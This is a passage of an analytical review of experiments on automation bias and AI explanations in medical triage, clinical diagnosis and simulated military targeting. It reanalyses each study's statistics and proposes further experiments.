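In triage, staff decide which patients to treat first or where to send them. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven Dutch health professionals to do this in a simulated pandemic. They sent patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home while beds ran out and the condition of those still waiting grew worse. After a round alone, they worked with the AI in three ways:

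| AI's role | Trust | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|
| Advises on every patient | Many changed their decision when the AI disagreed | Most felt in control and responsible for patients |
| Decides routine cases and leaves moral dilemmas to the human | All trusted its decisions | Most struggled to keep track of all the patients but valued being able to overrule it |
| Decides every case while the human watches | Some trusted it because it followed values they had set | All were uncomfortable, especially at being unable to overrule it |

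The professionals said the work went faster when the AI took the routine cases, but the researchers did not measure decision times. Everyone also went through the three arrangements in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected their views.

Most participants said they had too little time to use the explanations for the AI's advice. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read" and suggested pictures. Another, watching the AI decide alone, said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Participants still rated the explanations for the advice as mildly useful afterwards, with an average of 3.38 out of 5.

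The participants also mistakenly believed that the advice represented what doctors generally decide, when the researchers had built it from the choices of ten people who were not medical experts. One participant said that "all those other doctors probably know best", and another said this belief allowed him to ignore the explanations. A brief, accurate statement of the source might have protected these professionals better than the reasons given for each patient.

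These interviews are the most direct evidence that people skip explanations when busy. But there were only seven participants, and there was no slower version of the task, so they might have skipped the explanations even with more time.

In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) varied the explanations but not the time participants had. Their pilot study, part of a DARPA programme, involved 263 civilians with no medical or triage training. Participants read about pairs of casualties and chose whom to treat. They then saw a simulated decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case, and rated their trust in it. Some saw its explanation automatically, some had to press a button to see it, and some got none.

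Participants' trust depended more on whether the decision-maker had made the same choice as them than on whether or how an explanation was provided. When the choices matched, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high (p = 0.02). Compared with an explanation that participants could open with a button, the odds were 0.64 times as high with no explanation, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Displaying the explanation automatically made almost no difference (odds ratio 0.94, p = 0.82).

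Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had most effect on people who already agreed with the AI, but their estimates are of a larger effect on people who disagreed. Having no explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 among those who disagreed and by about 0.90 among those who agreed. The difference between these figures is not statistically significant, so the study does not establish which group explanations affected more.

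The pilot did not report decision times or participants' sense of control. It also cannot show whether their trust was justified, because the scenarios had no right answers. Its results describe how untrained people rate an AI they are observing, which may differ from how medics use one while casualties are waiting.

### Whether urgency increases automation bias

The studies differ in what they varied:

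| Study | Participants | Varied the time available | Varied whether people saw an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | Yes | No |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 159 and 316 lay people | Yes | No |
| Festor and colleagues, Nagendran and colleagues | 38 intensive-care doctors | No | No |
| van der Waa and colleagues | 7 health professionals | No | No |
| Smith and colleagues | 263 untrained civilians | No | Yes |

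The evidence that urgency increases automation bias comes from the first two rows. Pathology staff gave the AI's advice slightly more weight under a countdown, but wrong advice did not overturn their correct judgments more often. In one of two experiments, lay people under time pressure adopted significantly more bad recommendations, but only when the advice appeared with the question. These results support the modest claim that hurried people rely more on advice they see before forming their own view. That claim is weaker than the FDA's general statement that automation bias increases in urgent situations, though emergency alerts do usually arrive before people have formed a view.

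The lay experiment also suggests how much time pressure might matter. Participants who saw the advice with the question rejected 59 percent of bad recommendations without time pressure and 41 percent with it. Suppose we replace the invented figures in the calculation from the section on standards, using these rates for the catch rate, c, and the Wuhan students' results for the other numbers. Without time pressure, an explanation would be worth showing as long as an error weighed less than about 8.5 times as much as a correct decision, and time pressure would lower that threshold to about 5.9 times. The calculation combines different people and tasks, so it illustrates the size of the effect and does not set a limit for hospitals.

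No study here varied both the deadline and whether the explanation was true. An experiment to fill this gap would give trained staff the same cases with true or false explanations and short or long deadlines. Some of the advice would have to be wrong, and another group would need to see the advice without an explanation. Eye tracking could show whether people who accepted a false explanation had read it. Some of the false explanations should describe the patient accurately but misrepresent how the model reached its advice, since more time may not help anyone detect those.

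Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose a short deadline increased the harm from false explanations by 15 percentage points more than it increased the harm from true ones. Researchers would need about 1,300 decisions on wrong advice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, by a rough calculation that treats each decision as independent. If every participant received four wrong recommendations, the experiment would need about 320 clinicians, plus those in the group without explanations. The Michigan study of biased AI recruited 457.

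## Experiments with soldiers and simulated strikes

DARPA's programme on explainable AI was meant to help soldiers trust their machine partners appropriately. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues reviewed the programme's successes and difficulties and reported that people formed badly wrong ideas of how an AI worked and often clung to them. Someone with such a wrong idea may misread even a faithful explanation of the AI's output.

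Researchers have since tested soldiers, cadets and civilians on simulated strikes and similar tasks. Some experiments found that people defer to AI, and others found that people distrust it. Most gave participants advice without reasons, so they reveal more about reliance on AI than about explanations.

### A replica of a real targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler ran the largest of these studies. They replicated the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published their paper, *Black Box Warfare*, online on 2 July 2026. Participants assessed intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target and decided whether to approve a strike. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools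 vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a key question was whether soldiers would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when expected civilian harm was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

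More detailed information narrowed the gap between the AI and the human analysts. The second experiment added three items of source data to each strike scenario, according to a reader's notes below the paper's abstract, which is reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). According to the abstract, such features reduced the aversion to AI, while Shereshevsky writes that they eliminated the gap. The abstract's wording is safer, because a gap that researchers can no longer detect may still exist.

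Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions any wrong recommendations or false source data. They report how often soldiers approved strikes but not whether those approvals were correct. On this evidence, explanations make soldiers more willing to accept an AI's targets relative to a human analyst's, but it doesn't show whether explanations help soldiers reject a bad target.

Even the effect of source data on acceptance is less clear than it looks. Suppose 50 of 100 soldiers approve a strike when an AI recommends it and 60 of 100 approve the same strike when a human analyst does. Source data could close this gap by raising approvals of the AI's recommendation to 60, which would mean more strikes, or by lowering approvals of the analyst's to 50, which would mean fewer. If only the second experiment included source data, as the reader's notes suggest, then participants were not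 randomly assigned to see them, and other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to the result.

The finding of no automation bias is also narrow, because the researchers compared trust in an AI with trust in a human analyst. If soldiers approved 70 of 100 mistaken targets when an analyst selected them and 60 when an AI did, they would count as averse to the algorithm, even though they approved 60 wrong strikes on its advice.

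### When more approvals do more harm than good

The rule from the section on standards shows what is at stake if source data simply make soldiers more willing to strike. Suppose an AI selects 1,000 targets, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are mistakes, and source data raise approvals by 10 percentage points for both kinds. Soldiers then approve 90 more genuine targets and 10 more mistaken ones. Because the explanation has the same effect on good and bad advice, g equals l and the rule reduces to

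k < p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.9, the source data are worth showing only if a wrong strike does less than 9 times as much harm as a right one does good. With p = 0.73, the limit is 2.7. The soldiers were most reluctant to follow the AI when expected civilian harm was high, and k is likely to be largest then too. An explanation that overcomes their reluctance in those cases needs to help them tell genuine targets from mistaken ones.

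The calculation counts every approved strike on a genuine target as a benefit, which is generous. Shereshevsky notes that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. A soldier who rejects a lawful target proposed by an AI may be showing restraint rather than making an error. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany worry that AI will weaken this restraint by identifying lawful targets much faster than people can, although Shereshevsky notes that this argument is theoretical.

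Source data also fall short as an explanation because they describe the target but not how the model weighed the evidence, and even accurate data can mislead if relevant facts are left out. Suppose the screen shows that a man's phone was near a rocket launch, that he called a known fighter and that he visited a building the enemy uses. All three facts are true, but the system does not display a record it holds showing that he drives an ambulance. Clive Robinson, another reader of Schneier's post, asked how an analyst who sees some of the inputs can know whether others are missing.

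According to the abstract, explainable features also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. That would be valuable, but a soldier can think hard about three selected facts and still approve the wrong strike. Men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to the notes on Schneier's post.

### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

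An experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy, did include wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, selecting those aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, without reasons, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether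 it was right. They also varied whether participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it.

Kahn and colleagues analysed automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
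| Estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The second row makes automation bias look rarer than it was, because it also counts rounds in which the AI was right. The estimates below it cover only rounds with wrong advice, but they are still lower than the share of right answers that people gave up, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer. If cadets began with the right answer about as often as they did in the practice rounds, they abandoned it roughly 11 percent of the time when the AI contradicted it. The same calculation gives about 35 percent for the public. Both figures are rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft.

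The public scored close to chance in the practice rounds, so many of them had little reason to defend their first answer. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI, age and sex, none of which had a statistically significant effect. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so part of the cadets' advantage may be that they were better at recognising aircraft.

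Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures appear to exaggerate algorithm aversion. The cadets' figure represents 229 of 516 rounds. That total is about as many rounds as the cadets completed with AI advice at the easier level, and about half of that advice was right, so the 229 rounds would be nearly 90 percent of those in which cadets received right advice. This is believable only if the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer, agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but it also seems to count agreement with the AI as aversion.

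### Descriptions of how well a system was tested

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. Neither the testing nor the type of adviser had a significant effect on the matched public sample. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as calibrated trust, since a well-tested system deserves more weight.

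The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, because the researchers varied accuracy and testing separately. The description therefore didn't indicate how accurate the advice was, and the cadets relied on it more than the public did. Training in calibrated trust helps only when the test records are true. If a supplier described a poorly tested targeting system as thoroughly tested, soldiers trained to pay attention to test records might be easier to mislead than people who ignore them.

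The experiment does not show that training made the cadets more careful. Kahn and colleagues did not train anyone, and the groups differed in sex, nationality, technical education and the year they took part. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets also had no stake in being right, because they earned the extra course credit for finishing the survey.

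General attitudes to AI only weakly predicted who would follow wrong advice. On an overall trust scale from 0 to 1, cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. The groups differed much more on whether AI is more accurate than people. Among the public, the share who agreed exceeded the share who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets more disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points.

### Random advice about whom to kill

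*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference among civilians. Participants saw eight greyscale images of possible drone targets for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing either enemies or allied civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which kind it was and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants answered again, rated their confidence again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

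The robot introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized robot or a projected version of it. In the second, 423 people took part online with one of three virtual robots:

| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
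| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure may be slightly too low, because the other results for the second experiment imply an accuracy of at least 45 percent after disagreement. That would still be a loss of about 20 points.

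A humanlike appearance had little effect on how often people changed their answers. They reversed their identifications in 67.9 percent of disagreements with the talking humanoid and 65.1 percent with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Neither machine gave evidence for its answer, so advice alone was enough to mislead people, as it was with the doctors and radiologists in earlier sections.

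Participants' decisions to change their answers were reasonable given what they believed. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had been 49 percent confident on average, compared with 66 percent among those who didn't. Someone who is half sure, and who thinks the robot is right 70 percent of the time, should change their answer when it disagrees. The mistake was to think so highly of the robot without any evidence. In the second experiment, participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they were right 65 percent of the time and the robot was guessing. Accurate information about the robot's test results would have corrected that belief better than reasons for each answer.

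The robot's agreement also misled participants, making those who kept their answers about 16 points more confident even though the agreement contained no information. An officer who already suspects that a vehicle is hostile could gain the same false assurance from a system that also labels it hostile. Experiments that count only changed answers will miss this rise in confidence.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military targeting. Their participants were civilians with no other sensor or colleague to consult. They could deliberate for as long as they liked, but they could not use that time to check the advice because the evidence had already disappeared.

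### Advice with a moral reason

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested advice that came with a reason. They assigned 62 US military cadets to work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in command exercises. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. They first answered alone, then read advice to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians, and finally read advice to minimise civilian deaths.

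After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser changed their answers. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again, and 16 returned to their original answers. Each reason was true, because each option would have minimised the deaths mentioned in the reason for it. Most of these cadets followed the reason they had read most recently, so a system that displayed only one consideration could steer them without stating anything false.

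The cadets' decision had no right answer, so nobody can say whether the advice improved or worsened their choices. Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because the researchers kept asking. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values side by side, which seems wise for advice on whether a strike is proportionate.

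### Senior officers and labels on the battlefield

Senior officers also appear to care about how armed forces use and supervise a system. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI that would help leaders make strategic decisions. Lushenko varied several features of imaginary systems at once and measured how each affected trust. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that each officer judged nine randomly assembled scenarios.

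Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. Lushenko describes the features he varied as the use, outcomes and oversight of AI. These do not include reasons for individual recommendations, so the survey cannot show how much officers value such reasons compared with precision or oversight. It also measured what officers said about hypothetical systems, and the cadets' nearly average trust scores suggest that such answers predict behaviour poorly.

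In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe an Australian experiment with a simpler aid, software that labels objects such as people, vehicles and buildings. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without the labels. In fairly simple scenes, where participants were confident in what they saw, the labels made no significant difference to their choices. The researchers conclude that some fears about such software are premature and some hopes for it may be unfounded.

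A label identifies what the software has detected but gives no reason. In a clear scene, the user can check the label against the object and hardly needs the label or a reason. The result may not apply to a distant figure on a thermal camera, where the user can't tell a rifle from a shovel and the label may be the only clear information on the screen.

### Why some experiments find deference and others aversion

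Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared:

| Experiment | Participants | What came with the advice | Compared AI with a human adviser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Source data in the more detailed version | Yes | More approvals for human analysts, with a smaller gap when participants saw more detail |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | A description of the adviser's testing | Yes | Little difference between AI and human advisers |
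| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | A moral reason | Yes | About half changed their answer with either adviser |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 civilians | No reasons | No | Most gave way when the AI disagreed |

The Israeli researchers found that soldiers trust an AI less than a human analyst, while Holbrook and colleagues found that people often trust an AI more than their own judgment. These findings are compatible, since an officer may prefer a human analyst's target to an AI's and still accept too many of the AI's mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, so their participants might have deferred to anyone who disagreed with them.

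Whether people could check the advice probably matters too. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features and the Australian participants could see the scene, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the answer. That was a reasonable way to define an avoidable error, but it means their low figures come from the rounds least like a time-critical decision.

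The participants mattered too, since the public followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets on the same aircraft task. But roughly 35 percent of the public abandoned a right answer, well below the reversal rates in Holbrook's experiments, which suggests that the task also made a difference. No experiment gave soldiers and civilians both a checkable and an uncheckable version of the same task, so the effects of the participants and the task are hard to separate.

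Higher stakes do not reliably make people distrust AI. In the Israeli study, aversion to AI advice was strongest when a strike would harm many civilians, but Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot even after being reminded about children. They were still less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Both groups were therefore more cautious about killing civilians, but only the Israeli researchers tested whether this caution was greater when the advice came from an AI. All the deaths were imaginary, so the experiments can't show how fear of causing a real one would affect decisions.

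These experiments provide almost no evidence on time pressure. Kahn and colleagues limited how long participants could look at each aircraft, but they did not report the effect of the shorter limit on its own. Holbrook's participants had no deadline for their answers. None of these researchers recreated the conditions described in disputed press reports that Israeli officers approved AI-selected targets in about 20 seconds.

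Half of the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong. As in the medical experiments, such frequent errors may have made participants more cautious than they would be in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

Soldiers also usually work in teams, while these experiments tested people deciding alone. Colleagues can catch each other's mistakes, but automation may make them talk less. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the US Army psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often and discussed the decision less than crews with paper checklists. Hay wants the Army to test how confidence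 scores, ranked lists and colour-coded indicators influence tired soldiers in realistic exercises.

Such exercises could also supply the missing evidence on explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best against automation bias when they encourage users to verify the advice independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust. Researchers could use soldiers in the experiment proposed at the end of the previous section, and include mistaken targets for which the screen omits one important item. This would test whether source data encourage soldiers to verify the advice or increase their misplaced trust in it.

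## Trust after a false explanation, and attempts to correct it

Most of the experiments described so far measured single decisions, but doctors and soldiers use the same system for months, so a false explanation can also change how they treat its later advice. If they don't notice the fault, they may go on trusting the system too much and learn something untrue about their own field, while noticing it may lead them to ignore correct advice. The evidence on undetected faults comes from lay people and doctors, though much of it concerns false advice rather than false explanations. There is much less evidence on what people do after they notice a fault.

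### False reasons for the right answer

Spitzer and colleagues ran the building experiment in *Don't Be Fooled* from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology to test what people retain from a false explanation. They asked 160 lay people in the United States to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants classified six photographs alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone.

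OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations, none longer than three sentences. The false ones supported the correct style with details that were visible in the photograph but typical of another style. For example, one might call a building Art Deco because of its evenly spaced sash windows, which are typical of Georgian houses. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human coders.

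| Group (40 people each) | Right before | Right with help | Right afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 54% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 52% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanation | 59% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with false explanation | 52% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The "before" figures follow from the later scores and the gains that the paper reports.

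The advice was always right, so every error in the "with help" column for the last three groups was a rejection of good advice. People given false explanations rejected it in 14.0 percent of cases, compared with 7.5 percent for people given correct explanations (p = 0.021). The team of person and AI therefore did worse because of the explanation alone, though not significantly worse than the group that saw no explanation.

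Once the AI was removed, the false-explanation group scored 9.2 points below the correct-explanation group. The data do not support the abstract's claim that this difference reflects damage to people's ability to do the task. It could be due to chance (p = 0.085), and about 6.7 of the 9.2 points were there before anyone had seen an explanation. Both groups improved, the false-explanation group by 11.2 points and the correct-explanation group by 13.7. The correct labels probably taught people what each style looks like, even when the explanations beside them were false.

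The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read false explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046), though not significantly worse than people who had read correct explanations (p = 0.104). They could often name the style but gave wrong reasons for it. The hypothetical X-ray model that reads the hospital's printed letter could mislead a trainee radiologist in a similar way. After months of reading rationales about "patchy shadowing", she might learn to see pneumonia in faint shadows that mean nothing, and continue to do so at a hospital without the software.

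The false explanations hardly affected trust. Participants who had read twelve of them rated their trust in the AI at 47.1 percent of the scale, compared with 48.8 percent after correct explanations and 44.7 percent after advice alone. They could open a description of the three styles at any time and compare it with the explanation. The ratings suggest that few made the comparison, or that those who found a mismatch didn't mind as long as the answers seemed right. The session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment cannot show how long the wrong beliefs lasted.

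### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians correct a false belief once they see what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. After every decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

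The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
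|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

These experiments tested false advice more than false explanations, because the labels appeared on the screen without reasons. They are still relevant because people given a false explanation usually get less feedback than these physicians did.

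Part of the problem was that physicians who followed the labels saw results that seemed to confirm them. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and about 17 of the 30 others, of whom 14 recovered. Anyone who compared these totals would conclude that the AI was right, but the difference came from withholding a useful drug from more of the second group. To discover the error, the physician had to compare recoveries among treated patients only, about 19 of 27 and 12 of 17, while remembering 60 cases.

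That excuse is weaker in the second experiment, because about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group. But the physicians gave the drug more often to "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw about 16 of them recover after treatment, compared with 8 of the others. If they remembered these recoveries and forgot the untreated patients who also recovered, the useless drug would have looked effective, especially for the patients the AI had picked out.

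The physicians did not always change their decisions even when their beliefs were accurate. In the first experiment, their average rating for the "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly right, but they left 44 percent of those patients untreated. After the 60th patient, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Physicians who rated it higher did not follow the labels significantly more often.

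Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the label may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. No group in the experiments saw the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments cannot show that physicians deferred because the labels came from an AI. They do show that feedback on each patient was not enough to correct the error.

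### When people notice the fault

A doctor who catches a false explanation has reason to trust the system somewhat less. Suppose she has seen 50 alerts, 45 of them correct, and the next one is wrong. Her estimate of the software's accuracy should fall from 90 percent to about 88 percent. If she then ignores the next 50 alerts, she will avoid about 6 wrong ones but miss about 44 correct ones.

A larger drop in trust is reasonable if the same fault affects many cases. Once the doctor knows that a blood-culture order can raise the sepsis score, she should discount alerts for every patient with a recent order, but she has no reason to discount alerts for other patients. If an explanation is false and obviously silly, she cannot use it to work out which later alerts to doubt.

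Most of the evidence that people overreact concerns wrong advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) cite studies by Nourani and colleagues and by Vered and colleagues in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less afterwards, and work by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Vicente and Matute kept wrong advice out of the first ten cases in their own experiment so that a bad first impression would not distort the results.

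None of the experiments with clinicians or soldiers described here measured whether catching a false explanation makes people reject later good advice, so the size of any such effect in hospitals and armed forces is unknown. The closest medical result is from Kayser and colleagues, whose participants did worse when correct advice on an X-ray came with a poor explanation, but that effect was on the same X-ray, not on later ones. The soldiers in the Israeli study were averse to AI, but not because they had caught it in an error. A direct test would show half of a group of clinicians that an explanation was false, then give the whole group the same series of correct recommendations and count how many each half rejected.

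### Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong

Software can hide a doubtful prediction, along with its explanation, and leave the user to decide alone. Engineers call this selective prediction. They usually estimate its benefit by simulation, assuming that a doctor who is told the AI has abstained will decide as if there were no AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, as in the same team's Michigan study of biased AI. The main results concern the clinicians' choices about antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. In three of those six cases, the software marked at least one of its three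 predictions as potentially harmful. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked ones.

The results for those predictions were:

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

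Withholding the wrong predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them. It removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. It still left about 11 more patients untreated for every 100 who needed treatment than having no AI did, a statistically significant increase. The researchers note that missing a treatment may do more harm in these patients than giving one unnecessarily.

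Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the AI had found nothing, although each had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not rule the condition in or out. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other diagnoses. A tired doctor in an emergency department could easily read a deferral on sepsis as an all-clear. A message such as "not assessed, check for sepsis" might work better, but the study did not compare wordings.

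Experience with decision support tools may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used them before, withholding restored all 9 points of lost accuracy, and missed treatments were only 2 points above the level without AI. Among the 181 who had not, withholding restored 3 of the 12 points lost, and missed treatments were 13 points above the level without AI. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so training people on the tool might not produce the same result.

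The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to identify which predictions were wrong, an advantage the method would not have in practice. About 11 percent of the predictions they withheld were actually correct. Real software has to estimate from its own uncertainty which predictions are wrong, and will still display errors made with high confidence. An air-defence system that has received another aircraft's altitude readings may detect nothing wrong and therefore not withhold its advice.

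### Showing how reliable the AI is on similar cases

Software can display how often it has been right on similar cases instead of hiding its prediction. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) with 272 American adults, who judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80 percent of cases. The researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict the AI's mistakes. This model sorted the people being judged into groups with similar characteristics, and participants saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5 percent.

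Participants judged 10 practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after each whether they had been right:

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy of 80 percent | 79.6% |
| Answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The group shown the AI's accuracy on similar cases did 2.5 points better than the group shown only the AI's answer, but by a rough calculation, that difference could be due to chance.

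The averages hide a serious weakness. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors among the scored cases so that both figures were suitably low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. Their regression results imply that a typical participant followed wrong advice about this often:

| What participants saw | Figure correctly low | Figure misleadingly high |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62% | 84% |
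| Answer and confidence | 50% | 94% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 48% | 91% |

(Participants in the first row saw no figure, and their rates are for the same cases.)

Both figures made people more careful when the warning was right and less careful when there was none. Across all eight errors, neither figure significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Scores rose mainly because people accepted correct advice more often. The benefit of such a figure depends on what share of the AI's errors it flags. Here the researchers fixed that share at half, and the second model distinguished the first model's right answers from its wrong ones only 66 percent of the time.

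*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies this experiment's results to physicians and states that similar-case accuracy was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support that. People were more likely to follow those errors when shown similar-case accuracy than when shown only the AI's answer. The increase was smaller than with a confidence figure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also involved no physicians or medical decisions.

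A figure for how often the model was right in similar cases has an advantage over an explanation because it includes no claim about how the model reached its answer. A hospital can also check the figure against its own records. If the sepsis software had been right in only half of its alerts for patients with a recent blood-culture order, the doctor could use that fact without knowing the reason for it. In war, the figure may quickly go out of date, because past cases are a poor guide once the enemy changes tactics.

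### A confidence figure in place of prose

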